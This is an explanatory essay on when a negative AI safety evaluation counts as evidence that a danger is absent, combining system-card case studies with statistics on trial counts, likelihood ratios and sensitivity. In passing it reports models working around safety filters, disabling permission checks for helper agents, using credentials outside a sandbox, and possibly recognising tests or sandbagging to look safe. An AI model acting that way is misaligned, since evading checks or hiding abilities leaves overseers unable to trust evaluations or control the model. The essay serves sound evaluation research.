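# When a negative AI safety evaluation is evidence of absence: coverage, access and reporting

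## What a negative evaluation result is

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help a person make a biological weapon, or whether it tends to misbehave, for instance by deceiving its users. Evaluators give the model questions or staged situations and study its responses. The result is negative if they do not find the dangerous capability or behaviour, or find it only below a stated threshold. AI companies publish such results with their major models and use them to decide whether to release a model and how tightly to restrict it. A negative result can mean that the danger is absent, but it can also mean that the evaluators asked the wrong questions or stopped too soon.

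Some evaluations measure capability, which is what a system can do when pushed to its best, and others measure propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to itself. A model might be able to break into a company's network but almost never try. A capability test gives a false negative when the evaluators fail at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A propensity test gives a false negative when the model would have misbehaved in a situation the evaluators didn't stage, or when it behaved well because it could tell it was being tested.

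### Who tests, and how

Developers do most of the testing themselves. For example, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety evaluations. Governments also test models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has one of the largest teams. The other testers are private evaluators, many of them nonprofits, such as METR, which studies how much models can do on their own, and SecureBio, which studies biological risk. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that lobbies for independent checks on AI companies, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

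An outside test can change what a developer ships. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to its GPT-6.2 Astra model on 26 October 2026, three weeks before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester who tested only those would have reported a negative result and missed the early variant's weakness.

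Evaluators use a few methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, so it takes little effort to run across a wide range of subjects. In an agent task, the model receives tools and works through a many-step job, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts spend time with the model and try to get harmful help out of it or defeat its safeguards. Red teaming goes deeper than a benchmark but covers fewer topics. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that red teamers usually test each scenario only once.

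A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic reported. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The institute compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

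A threat model determines what to test. It is an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI system could help. Without one, a low score is hard to interpret. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area does not show how much the model could help in others.

### Four claims that rest on one clean result

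Suppose that a test ends and the evaluators have found nothing. People use that outcome to support any of four claims:

1. Nobody observed the thing in this test.
2. The thing happens at a rate below some figure X.
3. The model cannot do the thing.
4. The model is safe to release.

Only the claim about observation simply records what happened. A claim about a rate extends to uses that nobody tested, so it requires enough trials, trials that resemble those uses, and a way to detect the failures that occur. A claim of inability requires more, because it means that no realistic effort by a determined person would get the model to do the task. A model that fails at a task 99 times in 100 can still do it, and a patient user may simply try again.

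The claim that a model is safe to release is different, because it depends on the world outside the model: who will have access, which safeguards are in place, and how bad the harm would be. A developer may reasonably release a model that has a dangerous capability if the safeguards are good. A model that lacks one dangerous capability may still have others.

The wording of system cards makes it easy to confuse these claims. On the model's hacking skills, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". This literally describes what Anthropic has seen, but many readers will take it as a statement about what the model can do.

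### Claude Mythos 5.1, from observation to release

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, contains the whole passage. Both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is the general release, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users. One of the thresholds Anthropic tested against is CB-2, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

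The observation came from red teaming in which experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model. They scored its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert gave a 4. These scores accurately report what the panel thought, but the chemists' wide disagreement about the same model shows that the result depends on who sits on the panel.

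Another exercise gave evidence in the opposite direction. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group, its partner in the exercise, that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario. This does not show that the model crosses CB-2, because a plant pathologist with a doctorate is less expert than a world-leading weapons specialist. It is still evidence on the same question, whether the model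 can substitute for scarce expertise, and it is more direct evidence than a reviewer's rating.

From this evidence Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2. Besides the absence of a 4, it had reviewers' reports of specific faults: few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and figures for yield and dose that turned out to be guesses. Seeing why a model fails is better evidence of inability than seeing only that it failed. But the red teamers generally worked with an earlier "helpful-only" version, from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests, and the company thinks some of these faults may be more pronounced in that version than in the released one. If so, the testing understated what the released model can do.

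Anthropic released Fable 5.1 generally with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5, even though it had concluded that the model was below CB-2. The decision to release therefore did not rest on the negative result alone, and would still be sound if that result were wrong, as long as the safeguards held. Three weeks later, Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2 partly because, according to its model card, it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. This second judgment relied on the earlier finding, so any mistake in that finding would carry over to Opus 5.5.

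The biological tests yielded no rate, but the same card includes one from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. The monitors caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs). The monitors found no instances of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. The 0.01% figure covers only the cases that the monitors caught, so it approximates the true rate only if they miss very little. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it has tested at carrying out covert side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It is therefore also some evidence against treating the 0.01% figure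 as the true rate.

### Ruling in and ruling out

Large developers publish policies that set capability thresholds, and they decide whether each new model has reached them. They rule a capability in when they conclude that the model has reached the threshold, and rule it out when they are confident enough to act on the conclusion that it has not. One convincing demonstration can rule a capability in, but ruling it out requires an argument that the evaluators did not miss it.

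OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra is an example of ruling in. The company announced that the model met its Critical threshold for hacking and strengthened its protections in response. A single system card can both rule in and rule out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses separate groups of evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds for biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's determination that the larger model, Astra, meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol does not.

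A developer can also take a middle position between the two verdicts, in which it cannot rule the capability out and takes precautions as though the model had it. Anthropic did this early on with Claude Opus 4, according to a catalogue summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help with weapons that called for its "ASL-3" safeguards, so it deployed the model under them. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's safety summary for that model likewise "cannot rule out various thresholds". Anthropic takes the same position on Mythos 5.1, which it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, its threshold for help with known weapons. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic counts anything over 0.80 as notable. On a test of designing DNA that slips past the screening done by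 synthesis companies, it met every criterion for only 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic put little weight on that low score because the grading may reject some approaches that would work and pass some that would not.

Sometimes a developer draws no conclusion from a result. In a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated targets instead of people and appeared to have hit its ceiling.

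A negative result rules out a capability only relative to a threshold, and thresholds change. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic redefined its threshold for new weapons to be strictly harder to cross, and objects that the company's system card presented the change as a clarification. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold in this area. Two findings of "not crossed" from different dates may therefore concern different abilities.

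### What depends on the answer

The most visible decision is whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before it reaches the public. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's risk report takes much the same form, with numbered claims (one is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities) and a list of limitations.

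Developers also use negative results to decide how strongly to safeguard a model. In August 2026, OpenAI found that neither of two updated GPT-5.6 models reached its High threshold for self-improvement, and it kept its existing safeguards based on its overall assessment. If an evaluation like this misses a capability, the model has weaker safeguards than the developer's own policy requires, and the test results won't show the error.

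Developers also have legal duties. Anthropic uses one framework for assessing and reducing severe risks to comply with both California's frontier AI law and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Outside evaluators contribute to the risk findings and launch decisions under that framework. NPR reports that the AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers engage such evaluators. A developer may therefore rely heavily on its own negative results to show that it has complied.

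It is doubtful that negative results can show that a system is safe. Some time before February 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify this. The Institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit anything close to what a well-motivated actor could get from a model. It still considered evaluations critical as an independent check on companies' claims.

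The models of that period are long out of date, but evaluators told NPR similar things in September 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations were becoming less accurate as systems grew more complex. None of the evaluators took this as a reason to ignore the results. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce said evaluations were among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, though it was hard to say at any given moment whether they were sufficient. Mallen himself accepts a reassuring negative result from these evaluations. He sees fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not doing so in pursuit of some very long-term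 goal.

Whether a negative result justifies believing that a behaviour is absent depends on five conditions. The number of trials has to be large enough for the rate in question, since a model that fails once in a thousand uses will get through fifty independent trials without a failure about 95% of the time. The test needs sensitivity, a high probability of finding the behaviour if it is present in what was tested. It also needs enough coverage, which is the share of the relevant inputs, settings, model versions and behaviours that the evaluators examined. The evaluators need access, which means permission to query, inspect, change and read enough of the system for long enough. Finally, the model has to behave in the test as it would elsewhere.

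That last condition is getting harder to meet. Anthropic placed its newer model, Mythos 5.2, in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% may partly reflect better recognition of tests, as well as better behaviour.

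## When failing to find something is evidence that it is absent

The argument from an unsuccessful search to absence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the thing were present, this search would probably have found it.
2. The search did not find it.
3. So the thing is probably absent.

People seldom dispute the second premise, which is only a record of what happened. The argument depends mainly on the first, which is a claim about how good the search was. The empty result doesn't help us judge that claim, because careful and careless evaluators can both find nothing.

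The conclusion also depends on how probable the thing was beforehand. Suppose a person is 99% sure that a model can write working malware. If a test that would detect this skill nine times in ten does not find it, the person should still be about 91% sure. Strictly, the premises show only that the thing is less probable than it was before.

The argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has evidence that it is true. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, credits the philosopher Douglas Walton with pointing out that this argument sometimes works, though many people treat it as a fallacy. A lack of evidence refutes a claim that would certainly have produced evidence if it were true, but not a claim that would have produced none. In most real searches, the probability that the evidence would have turned up is somewhere between these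 extremes, so the argument needs numbers.

### The likelihood ratio of a negative result

The likelihood ratio compares how probable an empty result is in the two cases:

likelihood ratio = P(nothing found if present) / P(nothing found if absent)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an empty result if the thing is present, divided by the probability of an empty result if it is absent. If the ratio is 1, the result shouldn't change anyone's mind. The closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence of absence. The prior odds are the probability, before the test, that the thing is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the test.

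When a test never raises a false alarm, the bottom of the fraction is 1 and the top is one minus the sensitivity. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has some capability. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have it. A test with 90% sensitivity catches 180 of these and misses 20, while the 800 models without the capability all pass. So 20 of the 820 clean results are wrong, and a clean result leaves a 2.4% chance that the capability is present. A test with 30% sensitivity misses 140, so 140 of its 940 clean results are wrong, and the chance is 14.9%. Evaluators using either test could truthfully report that they found no sign of the capability, even though the first test cuts their estimate by a factor of about eight and the second by only about a quarter.

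False alarms weaken a negative result too. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that would get harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptably safe is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the success rate against acceptably safe models were 85% instead, the ratio would be 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67, and the failure would be much weaker evidence of safety. To interpret a failed attack, the reader therefore needs to know how often it works on acceptably safe models as well as on unsafe ones.

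### A small room, a warehouse and a net

Suppose a person has lost some keys and thinks there is a 50% chance that the keys are in a particular small room. Emptying every drawer and lifting the cushions would find the keys perhaps 95% of the time if they were there, so if this search fails, the chance that they are in the room drops to about 5%. If the room were a warehouse and the person only glanced in from the door, they might have a 5% chance of spotting the keys if they were there. Failing to see them would then lower the probability from 50% to about 49%.

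The same glance would be excellent evidence that the warehouse contained no elephant. Sensitivity therefore depends on both the search and the target, and a test that would reliably reveal an obvious capability may miss a subtle one. Even the thorough search of the small room gives no information about the room next door.

Repeating a search doesn't help if the search could never have found the thing. The astronomer Arthur Eddington made this point in *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939) with a story about a man who studies fish using a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. He would have caught no small fish whether or not the sea contained any, so the likelihood ratio is 1, even after a thousand casts. Similarly, running a benchmark repeatedly provides no evidence about a subject that none of its questions cover.

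### The slogan and its history

Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the earliest known printed use of "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard attributed it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Geologists were arguing about how foreign boulders had reached England. Henry Howorth doubted that a glacier had brought some of them, because he saw no moraine, the bank of debris that builds up at a glacier's front. He suggested that Danish pirates had used the boulders as anchors. Sheppard replied that someone had already identified a possible moraine, and that an ice sheet could have been there even without one.

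Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence. Some geologists thought that the land had once been under the sea and that floating ice had dropped the boulders. Bell answered that a sea at that level would have left traces all over the country. He allowed that some kinds of trace might be missing in a given place, but said that others would be sure to turn up. He also rejected the idea that later glaciers could have scraped the traces away. Brewer says that Bell violated his own phrase. But the two arguments are consistent if a glacier can easily leave no moraine that survives, while a sea covering much of the country would almost certainly leave some trace.

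The philosopher Elliott Sober expressed this distinction in terms of probability in a 2009 paper that Brewer discusses. In one of his examples, if finding a fossil intermediate between two species would raise the probability that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one must lower it. This is because the current probability is an average of the probabilities one would hold after each possible outcome. But very few animals leave fossils that anyone finds. If the chance of finding the intermediate were 1% with a shared ancestor and zero without one, the likelihood ratio of finding nothing would be 0.99, so finding nothing would barely lower the probability of a shared ancestor. Sober concluded that the slogan is false but often nearly true, and that it survives because people round a tiny difference down to zero.

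Stephens reaches a similar result and adds two conditions. First, somebody has to have looked. If nobody has studied a drug's side effects, the lack of reports is no evidence that the drug is safe. Second, the reasoning has to include everything the searcher knows. Untouched snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not if the searcher is staying with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks, because the snow would then look the same either way. Similarly, a model that sandbags can make the results of a capability evaluation look the same whether or not it has the capability.

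### "Negative" trials in medicine

Medical researchers have long misread negative results. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure. The trial enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If the difference that the researchers cared about had been real, the trial would have had a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance. The result was not significant, and the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

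The trial's nonsignificant result was almost no evidence that the difference was absent. At the conventional 5% level, a trial of two identical treatments comes out significant about 5% of the time, and this trial had about the same chance of a significant result if the difference was real. A nonsignificant result was therefore about 95% probable either way, so the likelihood ratio was roughly 1. The trial's confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) was more informative. It included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

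This trial was not unusual. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials from 1978 and 1979, none of which had found a significant difference. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

Trials that are mostly "negative" can together show that a treatment works. For streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug given after heart attacks, only five of 24 trials showed a significant effect, but chance alone would produce about one. Pooled data showed that this type of treatment cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland say doctors took a long time to appreciate the drug because the trials were judged individually. A developer that reports only that a model scored "below threshold" on each of a dozen tests discards the same kind of information, because a dozen scores just under the threshold mean something different from a dozen near zero.

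Altman and Bland recommend reporting how large an effect the data still allow. Their follow-up letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), criticised a trial's conclusion that removing the adenoids does not prevent further ear infections. The trial's confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

Burton, writing for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, says reviewers can conclude that a treatment "does not work" for practical purposes when a large body of evidence shows no detectable difference. The treatment may still have some effect, but one too small to matter. An AI evaluator can make the same kind of claim if the test would have detected anything big enough to matter. That depends partly on how many trials the evaluator ran and partly on how the evaluator measured sensitivity.

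### The objection that evaluations set only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that AI evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, so they can't show that a capability is absent. A model that completes a task can do at least that much. When a model fails, better prompts, better tools or further training might have let it succeed, and in their view evaluators have no principled way to tell whether it could have done better.

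Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a pair of tests of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, the model exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Google researchers on Project Naptime then gave it better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. Treating the 5% as a ceiling would have understated the model's ability by a factor of 20. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills from material supplied in the conversation.

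This objection is right that a negative result doesn't prove a capability is absent, but the result can still be weak evidence of absence. Barnett and Thiergart themselves write that a failed elicitation does not on its own give "strong evidence" that a capability is missing, which leaves room for weaker evidence. The GPT-4 Turbo case shows that one way of testing had low sensitivity, not that all negative results are worthless. For that to be true, evaluators would have to be as likely to find nothing in a capable model as in an incapable one, which isn't plausible in general. Evaluators who try several sets of tools, train the model on the task and use a version without refusals will find more than evaluators who type in a few questions, so their failure to find anything is stronger evidence.

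The objection succeeds against the claim that "no method of any kind could get this model to do it". Kaur agrees that a negative result hardly bears on that claim, however many trials were run. The objection is much weaker against the claim that "no realistic attacker could get this model to do it", because the evaluators only have to be better at elicitation than the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for misuse by people, provided that nobody steals the model's weights, since evaluators can have advantages such as fine-tuning. They thought the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of that standard. They don't accept it for a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to bring out.

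In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) assessed how strongly the evidence supported Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. For each claim in the argument, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment. They did not publish likelihood ratios, partly because they thought the numbers would be "highly subjective".

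### Different theories, different readings

That subjectivity leads to another objection, which is that people with different theories of how AI models work can read the same negative result differently. A model that recognised test questions and answered them harmlessly, but kept a dangerous ability for other occasions, would have the same test record as a harmless model. Someone who expects a capable model to behave like this will put P(nothing found if present) close to 1 and learn almost nothing from a clean result, while someone who thinks it far-fetched will take the result as strong evidence that the ability is absent, even if the two agree about every transcript.

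Evaluators who hold neither extreme view also face a limit. Suppose an evaluator thinks that, if the capability is present, there is a one in ten chance that the model would hide it on every test of this kind. The likelihood ratio can then never fall below 0.1, even after a million clean trials. Kaur argues more generally that if a model settles on a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, every result reflects that one choice, so together the results provide no more information than the choice does.

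Geologists similarly disagree about when the Earth's crust began to move in plates. Some rocks, such as blueschist, may form only where plates collide or slide under one another. These rocks are almost entirely missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate movement had not begun before then. Others reply that erosion destroyed the older rocks, that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster, or that plates could move in those conditions without forming blueschist. According to Brewer, both sides accept that the rocks are missing but disagree about how probable that would be if the plates had been moving.

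Stern points out that traces of plate movement survive from around 1.8 to 2 billion years ago and from a later period. He infers that any traces from the time between would have survived too. His argument works like a positive control in a laboratory, which checks that a method can detect something by trying it on a sample known to contain it. Both are weaker if the known case differs from the one being investigated. For example, something peculiar to the intervening period might have destroyed the rocks. Likewise, evaluators can check a test on a model known to have a capability, but the model they care about may be better at recognising tests.

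Brewer instead concludes that scientists are right to treat absence as evidence even when they had little chance of finding anything, because doing so prompts them to examine their assumptions. This is a good reason to do more research, but it does not make what they were looking for any less likely to exist, so a developer deciding whether to release a model can't rely on this argument.

### How strong a negative result must be

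How far the likelihood ratio has to fall depends on what is at stake. Kaur derives a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing a model with a danger that the tests missed, divided by the cost of delaying a safe model needlessly. Releasing is the better bet if the odds that the danger is present, after the test, are no higher than 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the ratio must be no higher than

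tau = 1 / (L × prior odds)

A regulator who thinks a missed danger would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds (prior odds of 1), needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. If the test raises no false alarms, this requires a sensitivity of at least 99%. Kaur's more discriminating campaign, with a ratio of 0.11 for each failure, would have to fail in three independent runs, because two failures give a ratio of 0.012, slightly above the threshold.

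In the earlier example, a negative result from a test with 90% sensitivity lowered the probability from 20% to 2.4%. With L at 100, that isn't low enough, because the ratio was 0.1, above the tau of 0.04. The table gives tau for several starting points, and the sensitivity that a test without false alarms would need for each.

| Prior probability of the danger | tau if L = 100 | Sensitivity needed | tau if L = 1,000 | Sensitivity needed |
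|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 96% | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| 5% | 0.19 | 81% | 0.019 | 98.1% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1% | 0.099 | 90.1% |

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the prior. With L at 100, a developer that is already 99% confident that its model is harmless needs almost no testing, and a developer eager to release has a motive to start with that much confidence. A low prior probability of harm therefore needs its own justification. Anthropic tries to justify one by pointing to the resemblance between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

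The cost ratio is also open to dispute, and no test result can settle it. Altman and Bland raised the same issue in 1995, when they asked whether a lack of clear evidence justified inaction on public health matters, such as the possible spread of mad cow disease from cattle. They thought it mattered more to look for evidence against a possible harm when the harm was more serious and more people were exposed to it.

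A developer can also lower L by adding safeguards. If they would prevent nine-tenths of the expected harm from a missed danger, L falls from 100 to 10, and from even odds the negative result needs a ratio of only 0.1. The evaluator who sees a one in ten chance that a capable model would hide its ability on every test cannot get below 0.1 by running more tests of the same kind. Without the safeguards, that evaluator would need a ratio of 0.01, which would first require other evidence that the model was not hiding its ability.

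## How many clean trials are needed to show that a failure is rare

Suppose evaluators send a model 520 harmful requests and it refuses every one. Call the model's failure rate p, where a failure is a harmful answer. If each request is an independent trial, the probability of getting through n requests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean result surprising, and statisticians conventionally reject any rate that would produce a result this clean less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

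(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 520 requests this is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. It is the test's 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at that level of confidence.

A shortcut gives almost the same answer. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is very close to −3, and when p is small the logarithm on the left is very close to −p, so

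p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits its formal statement to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule overstates the bound for small tests (30% after ten clean trials, instead of the exact 26%), but the difference is negligible for 520 trials.

The rule of three applies only when there are no failures. The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) handles any number of failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the test would have a 5% chance of producing so few failures. One failure in 520 trials gives an upper limit of about 0.91%, and no failures gives the 0.57% above. These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit for 520 trials without a failure to 0.71%.

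The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above 0.57% would have failed at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.57%, which also depends on what the evaluators believed beforehand. Someone who initially considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would end up almost exactly 95% sure that the rate is below 0.57%, but that is a very pessimistic starting assumption.

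### What a clean test leaves open

If the model receives ten million similar requests a day, a failure rate of 0.57% means about 57,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 520 clean trials can't reliably distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from zero. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests completes the test without a failure 59% of the time, which Kaur calls false certification. The test's sensitivity to that failure rate is therefore 41%. Reducing the chance of false certification to 5% at that rate takes about 3,000 prompts.

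| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that bound, with ten million requests | Chance that a model failing 1 in 1,000 passes | Chance that a model failing 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14,000 | 12% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | under 0.01% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 | practically nil | 37% |

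The sizes of 520 and 2,100 come from real tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none has enough to do so at 1 in 1,000.

Showing that a new model is safer than the old one takes more prompts than bounding either model's failure rate. If the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one half as often, evaluators need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

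### The evidential ceiling

Kaur's preprint, from July 2026, combines these calculations with the likelihood ratio. Let p be the failure rate of a risky model, and let an acceptable model fail at some fraction r of that rate. After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Kaur mostly sets r to one half, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. With 520 prompts, a clean result has a ratio of 0.07 if the risky rate is 1 in 100, which is strong evidence that the model is acceptable, but 0.77 if the risky rate is 1 in 1,000, which is hardly any evidence.

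The evidential ceiling of a test is the largest factor by which any one result could shift the odds, given the number of trials evaluators can run. In a benchmark, the most reassuring possible result is no failures on the largest number of prompts they can run, so that result sets the ceiling for evidence of safety. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise it.

The ceiling implies a boundary. If the decision-maker will accept a likelihood ratio no higher than tau, and evaluators can afford N prompts, the lowest failure rate that a clean benchmark can address is approximately

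−ln(tau) / (N × (1 − r))

Kaur proves that above the boundary, some number of clean trials within the prompt budget is enough, while below it no benchmark within that budget is enough, however varied its prompts. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds of danger only if the risky rate is above about 1 in 72,000. If a regulator needs the odds cut to a hundredth, the rate must be above about 1 in 11,000. That regulator needs 915 clean prompts for a risky rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

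A benchmark can become informative without more trials if its graders become stricter. When they also count borderline answers as failures, failures become more common, and the same number of trials can provide more evidence about them. But that evidence concerns a broader and milder kind of failure, so the developer needs some reason to think that mild failures are correlated with catastrophic ones.

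Kaur also works out when a run with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at a risky rate of about 1 in 750. Below that rate, the failure is stronger evidence. At 1 in 10,000, for example, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is risky, while a clean run reduces them by less than 3%. Above 1 in 750, the clean run is stronger evidence, and Kaur uses this to argue that critics have been too quick to dismiss benchmarks.

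This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. At a risky rate of 1 in 100, seeing no failures in 520 trials divides the odds of danger by about 14. But a single failure also lowers the odds, by a factor of about 7, because a risky model would have failed about five times. Kaur notes this reversal. The comparison at that rate is therefore between two reassuring results. A single failure counts against the model, but less strongly than a clean run counts in its favor, only when the risky rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

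Kaur, the preprint's only author, works in the research group of APIsec, a security company. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and the formulas are correct. The verdicts on particular benchmarks are less certain, because developers publish few usable figures for their strongest models and Kaur had to assume the failure rates. The choice of r also matters, because evaluators need only about half as many prompts if an acceptable model is one that never fails rather than one that fails half as often.

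### What counts as one trial

All of these calculations assume independent trials, and real tests often have fewer than they appear to. Benchmark writers commonly take a small number of templates and produce many variants of each. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse its siblings, so the siblings add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

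1 + (m − 1) × rho

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and rho is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If rho is 0, every prompt counts in full. If rho is 1, only the number of families matters.

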